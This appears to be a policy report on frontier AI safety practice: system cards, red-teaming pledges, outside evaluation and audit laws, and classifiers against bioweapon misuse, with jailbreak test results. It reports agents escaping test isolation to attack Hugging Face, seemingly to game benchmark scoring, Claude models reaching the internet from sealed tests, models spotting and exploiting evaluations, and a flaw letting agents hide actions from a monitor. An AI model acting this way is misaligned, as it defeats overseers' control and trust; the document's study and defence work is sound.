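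Publication of system cards then largely recovered. OpenAI had published no card for GPT-4.1, but it did publish the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, a variant in an existing family. Google, whose earlier card had been short and late, published a 217-page report for Argon.

By February 2026, the arguments were more about whether companies had done what their documents said. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, described two disputes from that month, drawing on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks such commitments. The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated High for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour at that level. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards,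 but conceded on page 29 that they might appear to fall short of the framework.

OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule to apply only to models that could also act independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, including thezvi, thought the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the dispute before release.

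The other dispute began when Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model, which would mean the public had used a frontier model for seven days before its card appeared.

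An earlier case shows that a company may not apply a published limit to all its models. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replied that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own.

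### What the official texts require

Red-teaming and public reporting were among the eight White House commitments of July 2023. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming for weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous control of systems, and wider risks to society and national security. They also promised public reports on a model's abilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety tests.

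The White House red-teaming commitment set no minimum number of testers or testing period, and it did not require a company to delay a model after a bad result. The White House also created no way to check compliance. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 eventual signatories on public evidence up to the end of 2024 and found an average of 53% across all eight commitments, from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. These scores may understate what the companies did, since only the public reporting commitment required them to publish anything.

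In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report red-team results to the government, a duty that ended when his successor revoked the order. The EU's AI Act then required "adversarial testing", another term for red-teaming, under Article 55.

The safety chapter of the EU Code, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is more detailed. It lists red-teaming as one example of a suitable evaluation, so signatories could in theory use other methods, but they would struggle to avoid something similar. They must include open-ended testing, check whether their safeguards withstand attack, and match the skills of the attackers they fear. Testers must have adequate access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

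The Code also requires a Safety and Security Model Report, which resembles a system card but has a different reader. The company sends it to the AI Office, without redactions except where national security law requires them, by the time the model goes on the market. The report must contain:

- a detailed argument that the remaining risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would stop being true;
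- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outsiders;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each.

The random samples address a weakness that OpenAI admitted in GPT-4's card, which was that OpenAI had chosen the examples itself. The Code also lets a company deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company has already sent an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro was about that long.

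The company still sets its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable, subject to the AI Office's later scrutiny. The public may see much less than the AI Office, because signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive details. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, but largely lets them choose how to test and how much detail to give.

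### Why presence outran quality

Red-teaming and system cards spread quickly among the companies that were already talking to the US government. In July 2023, days before the White House announced its commitments, Anthropic and Meta released their main models with reports that covered red-teaming, and Google did so by December. Four of the nine developers had published such reports within nine months. The government's early request probably helped standardise the practices, but it cannot have started them.

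Cost is a better explanation. GPT-4's exercise needed about 50 outside experts, a small expense for a company training frontier models. A system card mostly reports tests the company has already run, and it also works as advertising. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 was its most capable model at cyber tasks is a warning, but customers who want a capable model will also notice it. Protecting model weights costs more and is less visible. Signatories averaged only 17% on that pledge in the study by Wang and colleagues, although secrecy may explain part of the gap.

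Neither red-teaming nor publishing a system card obliges a company to act on the findings. A company can publish a worrying result, explain why it is acceptable and release the model the same day. The lack of obligation made both practices easy to adopt, but it is also a large part of why their quality lagged. The developer chooses the tests, the comparisons and the wording, and a system card can cover red-teaming in one vague sentence.

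Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Argon showed much more of it than earlier models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought Anthropic had made the right decision about that model but that its process was breaking down.

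There is a reasonable case that even a mediocre system card is useful, because it gives critics something to check. OpenAI was not required to report that its new models were easier to jailbreak, and thezvi, who is usually critical of the company, praised it for reporting such things plainly. Outsiders could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules over GPT-5.3-Codex only because it had published page 29.

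### The dates

Months run from GPT-4's release.

| Milestone | Red-teaming | System cards |
|---|---|---|
| First documented use | 14 March 2023 (0) | 14 March 2023 (0) |
| Joint pledge (White House) | July 2023 (4) | July 2023 (4) |
| Majority use | August 2025 at the latest (29) | August 2025 at the latest (29) |
| Official code (EU Code) | 10 July 2025 (28) | 10 July 2025 (28) |
| Law enacted | June 2024, AI Act (15) | 29 September 2025, SB 53 (31) |
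| Duty in force | 2 August 2025 (29) | 1 January 2026 (34) |

Two of these dates depend on which events one counts. Starting from DALL·E 2 would add 11 months to every interval. The G7 countries' October 2023 code of conduct for AI developers already called for both practices in general terms, and counting it as the official code would shorten the 28-month interval to about eight months.

The fifth developer to publish a system card with adversarial tests was xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments. Its card for Grok 4 came about 20 months after the fourth developer's, so only four large American companies adopted the practice quickly. System cards took 34 months to become a legal duty and safety frameworks took 27, because the same California law covers both and system cards started earlier.

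## Third-party evaluation and audit

A developer chooses the tests behind its system card and writes up the results itself. In third-party evaluation, an outside body does at least part of that work. The practice came to public notice in March 2023, when OpenAI disclosed that a small team called ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 before its release.

Beth Barnes started ARC Evals at the Alignment Research Center in 2022, after three years at OpenAI. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she left OpenAI partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing AI safety tests. ARC Evals became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023.

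OpenAI's system card reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. But ARC had not tested the final version or done its own fine-tuning, and a reliable judgment of the risk would have required both. Fine-tuning might have brought out abilities that ordinary prompting missed. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies as piloting "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", without formal arrangements or commitments on access.

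### Government testers

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. Neither had the legal power to demand access to models, so both depended on agreements with companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

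The UK and US AI safety institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the new names as an example of how safety has faded from official language.

Testing before release still grew. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June created only a voluntary scheme. Around the same time, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, four of the nine developers had agreed to let the US government test their models before release. According to CSIS's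 list, Meta is the only American company among the nine without an agreement.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluation tests a model or its safeguards, while an audit checks whether the company follows its own safety framework or the law. A developer could skip a review that its framework requires and still have a model that passes every test, and only an audit would catch that. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about compliance, so more tests of the model could not have settled it.

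METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, judging whether the evidence supports the company's argument that a risk is low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this part of the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

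How much outside testers can learn depends on what the developer gives them. Access before release leaves the developer time to fix the problems testers find. A helpful-only version lets them test what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Training records can help them work out whether training rewarded a model for misbehaving, which they might never discover by questioning the finished model. If they aren't allowed to publish their findings, they can warn only the company.

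In a 2026 pilot, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, and the work ran from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts, and the devices OpenAI lent them stayed on the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

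OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose any redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and also found several new vulnerabilities, as METR reported in March. If one or two outsiders can do that in three weeks, the companies' own testers are probably missing many vulnerabilities.

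### The fight over a legal duty

California came close to requiring outside checks in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which proposed third-party evaluations in June 2025. In July legislators amended SB 53 to require independent audits from 2030, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described this as one of several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Under the law as passed, developers need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

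The first version of New York's RAISE Act also required third-party evaluation, but after fierce opposition, the version the governor signed in December 2025 required only disclosure.

CSIS attributes these retreats to industry opposition. Companies prefer flexible rules that leave decisions to them, and an outside evaluator with legal backing takes some of those decisions away. In Europe, industry argued that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. The argument had some basis, since the Act lets a developer evaluate its own model. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

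The result in Europe was a compromise. Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code's safety chapter requires signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions:

- The model is similar to an existing one that the company can treat as safe enough.
- The company cannot find adequately qualified evaluators.

A company that updates its models every few weeks could use the first exception often. The second lets a company use the shortage of evaluators as a legal excuse, although the AI Office could still ask how hard it had looked for one.

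Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. The audit must include an assessment of the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version and send them to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. A company that doesn't get an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

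### When the tests escaped

The break-in at Hugging Face, five days after Pritzker signed, is the best argument so far for outside oversight. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July during a cyberattack evaluation. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but METR's investigation found that they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* described the attack as an attempt to cheat on a benchmark, but METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

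On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed attacks by Claude models during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The models had reached the open internet from environments that Anthropic believed were sealed. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

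Both sets of incidents happened during the companies' own safety-related testing. They raised doubts about how the companies ran their tests, and an outsider can't check that by questioning a model.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the investigators first got two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

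### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes working with an external auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide who would control the findings. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which relied on unnamed sources, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October because they feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions,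 and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that an embedded METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

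Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it announced agreements with four assessors, whose tasks and limits thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out at length:

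| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may withhold information and redact evidence |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
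| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it may not publish results about internal-only models |

Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An employee not on a pre-approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

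Much of this access is real, and few outsiders have ever seen training data or unreleased versions of a model. But thezvi is right that it falls short of Altman's promise, and he makes the more important point that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. All four are evaluations, and nobody has yet agreed to audit those commitments.

The employees whom assessors most need to hear from may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*) that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

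### California regulates the auditors

California returned to the subject on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, according to Mondaq. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 1 January 2029. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must prove to the state that they have the expertise to assess AI risks.

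Neither law requires a developer to get an audit. SB 813 does offer an incentive, because an audit may help a company's defence if someone sues over harm caused by its model. Having had the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which is close to how American courts already treat industry custom.

Nine days later Newsom sped up the schedule. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 for the auditor registry. It also told the agency to study whether the state should require large frontier developers to host verifiers on site. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that this revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

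The recommendations published on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include compulsory independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, against baseline standards that the state would set. These are still proposals, and legislators have removed a weaker requirement before.

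### Are there enough evaluators, and can they be independent?

Few people can evaluate and audit AI systems. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, and the other specialist groups are small too. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, warned then that governments might be relying on safety tests that did not exist. Illinois's 2028 deadline gives auditors time to hire and train, but they also need someone to pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model.

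The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable. An evaluator who has read the training code would be valuable to a competitor, and model weights are worth stealing. Escorts and company-owned devices reduce the risk without stopping the work, as the summer pilot showed. Reuters also reported the idea of barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would hinder evaluation more, because it would shrink an already tiny pool of evaluators and prevent them from comparing companies.

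The hardest objection to answer is that third-party evaluators depend on the companies they assess. The developer chooses its evaluators, sets the scope and can decline to invite them back. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free access and computing credits, which it needs to do them. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture might not meet the independence rules in AB 1405, although its work for Anthropic may fall outside that law.

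However, METR has publicly criticised a company whose access it needs, and its review of the February risk report was critical. This is good evidence of METR's independence, but little evidence about evaluators who are paid or who need approval to publish. A law could set minimum access and publication rights for all evaluators. Illinois has done part of this, but companies will still choose and pay their auditors, much as they do for financial audits.

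### The dates

Months again run from GPT-4's release.

| Milestone | Third-party evaluation | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| First documented use | 14 March 2023 (0) | No clear case; METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report comes closest |
| Joint pledge | July 2023, White House commitments (4) | 29 September 2026, White House Accord (43) |
| Majority use | June 2026 at the latest (39) | Not reached |
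| Official code | 10 July 2025, EU Code (28) | None in the US or EU |
| Law enacted | None in the US or EU | 6 July 2026, Illinois (40) |
| Duty in force | None in the US or EU | 1 January 2028, Illinois (58) |

The majority date rests on a lenient standard. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, and xAI counts as the fifth because of its agreement with CAISI. An agreement doesn't mean a test was completed, though xAI has also given METR access for evaluations. The date for the audit pledge is lenient too, since a company can satisfy the Accord with an evaluator and no auditor.

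Companies promised outside testing within four months of GPT-4's release. More than three years later, neither the EU nor any American state requires it outright. Illinois, however, required audits before the companies had jointly promised them and before any of the nine companies had clearly published one.

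## Classifiers that block biological and chemical misuse

A misuse classifier runs during every conversation, whereas evaluators and auditors examine a model occasionally. The classifier stops the exchange when it detects forbidden content.

Frontier developers added classifiers against biological and chemical weapons because they could not rely on training alone to make a model refuse. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which draw detailed answers to nearly every question in a field and so have much the same effect as removing the safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a novice trying to make such a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, a single harmful answer does little damage compared with a jailbreak that works every time.

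### From a list of rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) explains how Anthropic builds its filters. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry. The allowed topics are as necessary as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples tends to block chemistry in general.

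Anthropic then has a helpful-only model write questions on every topic in the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples to produce more, and another model writes mock attacks. The company adds many harmless conversations from outside contractors, not from its customers. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new training data.

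The first system had two classifiers. One read the user's whole prompt. The other read the answer as the main model wrote it, and after each token (a word or piece of a word) it estimated the probability that the complete answer would turn out harmful. Once that estimate passed a threshold, the answer stopped. Training had to reflect the fact that a single high estimate ends the answer, whatever the later ones would have been. So if p is the estimate at each token, the score that Anthropic trained on was:

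score at token t = (1 − ω) × p_t + ω × max(p_1, …, p_t)

The weight ω started at 0 to keep early training stable and rose to 1 by three-quarters of the way through. At that point, only the highest estimate so far counted.

Slower, more powerful classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks that the live filter missed. Anthropic also pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, but fixing a basic flaw exposed by an attack might take months. NTI's *Risky Business*, an article from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that OpenAI also has time to notice someone who has to keep asking for weeks.

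### The first tests

The January 2025 paper tested two systems, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

The first of these classifiers was a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours (the best estimate is 4,720) and filed 113 reports. No report got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Anthropic required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports. One report appeared to succeed completely, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered. Anthropic did not count this against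 the classifier, though a real attacker could still have used the error.

Sharma and colleagues considered what partial success might mean for an attacker building a weapon that takes many steps. They supposed that the attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offered the model only as an illustration, because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

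The prototype had a disqualifying fault. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

Anthropic therefore built a second system, for chemical weapons only, with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of allowed topics. In automated tests on attacks kept out of the training data, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and under 5% succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

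The system that had held up well against human attackers was not commercially viable, and the more usable version had been tested only against automated attacks. A public challenge partly filled this gap. Of the 339 people who got past the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Universal jailbreaks were still possible, but they had come to require considerable time and skill.

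### Activation in May 2025

Anthropic turned on classifiers of this kind when it activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Its policy required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon, and acknowledged that others might interpret the requirement more strictly.

Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. That is a great improvement on the earlier situation, when anyone who searched could always find one, but it still allows for dozens of such days a year. Anthropic argued in response that most jailbreaks also make the model less competent and that it would hear about public ones quickly.

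Anthropic disclosed other weaknesses. The classifiers in use were smaller than those the public had attacked and might be easier to beat. Protection was also weaker against weapons that need only a little advice or that differ from the ones Anthropic had planned for. In pre-release tests, the classifiers caught every item from an internal trial about planning an attack, but only 64.6% of the questions in a public set related to weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic did not expect to catch them all, because the set's makers had left out the most dangerous material.

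### A cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier

In January 2026 Anthropic published a redesign in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It addressed a defect in the older system, whose output classifier read an answer without the question that prompted it. The redesign replaced the older system's two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both together. The new classifier was harder to get past but took 50% more compute to run.

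Checking conversations in two stages reduces the compute that classifiers need. A lightweight first check screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a better classifier. Because the first check never refuses a conversation itself, fairly frequent false alarms are acceptable.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. It scores harmfulness using a learned weighted sum of the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it writes. Because the model has already computed these, the probe adds almost no computation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

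Anthropic labels a whole conversation as harmful or harmless, but a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would therefore push the probe to flag these harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest, so that it could score the harmless parts low without penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger the probe.

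In service, the probe refers about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The two then decide together:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers had people attack each version. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

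| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100%) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, two separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and none found a way to get all eight answers at half the detail. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long "shadow" trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began on 1 December 2025. The system ran alongside the product without affecting what users saw.

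The compute figures are impressive, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the previous generation's rate and about two at the rate of the two-stage system without a probe, so the result is encouraging but could be luck. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

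The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the year before, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is. In the paper's table, the previous generation had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two of the other designs refused slightly less than the final one.

### What the classifiers cost

The 23.7% in the first paper is what the classifiers add to the cost of running the unguarded model, while the 3.5% in the second is the new system's cost as a share of the previous classifiers' cost. Multiplying the two suggests that the new system adds a little under 1% to the model's running cost. This is a rough guess, because the "previous generation" in the second paper was not exactly the system measured in the first.

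Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from the same month, said that bioweapons classifiers made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models for users. As a share of the total, the 23.7% overhead would have been about 19%. OpenAI has said that safety reasoning took up to 16% of its total computing in some launches, but that figure covers more than biology.

A cost of five per cent matters to a company with thin margins and many users, but it is much less than a frontier developer would lose by withholding the model, which was the alternative under Anthropic's policy at the time.

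### Who followed

OpenAI activated similar protections in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and carry out tasks. The company had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as though it could. OpenAI was also the first of the two companies to describe a two-stage design already in use. A fast classifier checks whether a passage concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model classifies the content as weapons work, risky research that also has peaceful uses, or general science, which determines whether the user may see it. The system monitors users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. Anthropic's first stage screens for harmful content, not just for a topic.

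OpenAI published error rates, which few companies do. The topic classifier caught 96% of biology-related content. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the content it should have blocked, and about 35% of what it flagged was permissible. The main model, trained as an earlier line of defence, gave safe answers to 88% of one set of difficult prompts and 97% of another. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an analysis by a site that tracks the companies' safety practices, rated these safeguards "moderately robust" and warned that sophisticated users might get past them more often than the test sets did.

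The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all of them. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing, but judged the AI agent harder to jailbreak on biology than comparable models. OpenAI also gave people with science degrees in other fields two quizzes on making biological agents, one with the safeguarded AI agent and one with only a search engine and other ordinary resources. Average scores with and without the AI agent were 50.5% and 44.7% for one biological agent, and 36.9% and 37.8% for the other. The study could reliably detect only a large effect, so it may have missed a modest one.

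In August 2025 Google DeepMind and xAI also acknowledged that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared the four companies' disclosures and found them very unequal:

- Anthropic and OpenAI had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their filters were fairly robust, although neither had made a complete case for safety.
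- Google DeepMind used classifiers for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but its report included almost nothing about them, not even that they block bad answers.
- xAI had "deployed filters" against biological and chemical weapons abuse without explaining what the filters were or how well they worked.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, places these safeguards under the company's own risk framework. xAI claimed that the model answered almost no harmful requests even with the filters off. AI Lab Watch doubted this, because Grok 4 did not refuse direct questions about making a nerve agent, though it allowed that xAI might have meant its filters to be narrow.

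Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body that includes Meta, found that every member's safety framework included automated monitoring of inputs and outputs. Only some of the frameworks mentioned classifiers trained for the purpose. This is evidence that Meta has a monitoring policy, but it does not establish that Meta runs such a filter against biological misuse.

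Neither comparison covers Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai in any detail. AI Lab Watch said that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "doing basically nothing on safety", but that sweeping claim provides no evidence about filters. Mistral signed the EU Code, so it would have to describe its protections to the AI Office for any model in the highest-risk class. The three Chinese companies must keep politically forbidden content out of their public services in China, but this doesn't show that they also screen for help with weapons.

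### Copies that nobody can filter

Meta, Mistral and the three Chinese developers have all released models with open weights, which anyone can download. A developer can screen traffic on its own website or paid service, but not on copies running on other people's computers. It can publish a classifier for others to use, as Meta did with Llama Guard, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on.

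Developers of open models therefore need protections inside the model itself, and these are weaker. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, but research on dangerous pathogens also makes a model useful for vaccine work, and a model may still piece together a dangerous answer from harmless sources. They can try to remove knowledge from a trained model, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, others can sometimes restore it with modest effort. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is also less robust when users can retrain it.

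Unfiltered open models limit how much any one company's classifier can achieve. If an open model is nearly as capable as the company's model, a determined person will use the open one, and the classifier prevents only the extra harm that the better model could do. Stolen weights limit classifiers in the same way, so AI Lab Watch considers misuse through a company's own service a smaller problem than theft.

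### Why they spread, and what held them back

The companies' capability thresholds seem to have mattered most. Between May and August 2025, four developers stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Their own frameworks then required protections, and a filter was one of the few available that did not involve withholding the model. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop classifiers.

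Falling costs cannot explain that first wave, because the cheaper design came half a year later. Lower costs do make it easier to keep using classifiers, and may also have helped the method be adopted against other dangers. With GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI added classifiers that read a model's activations to detect cyberattacks.

Pressure from peers is plausible but harder to prove. Anthropic noted in February 2026 that some companies had built filters similar to its own. But OpenAI was only two months behind, had its own threshold to meet, and had evidently been working on its system for some time. The two companies probably influenced each other, since the Anthropic researchers discussed OpenAI's two-stage system in their 2026 paper.

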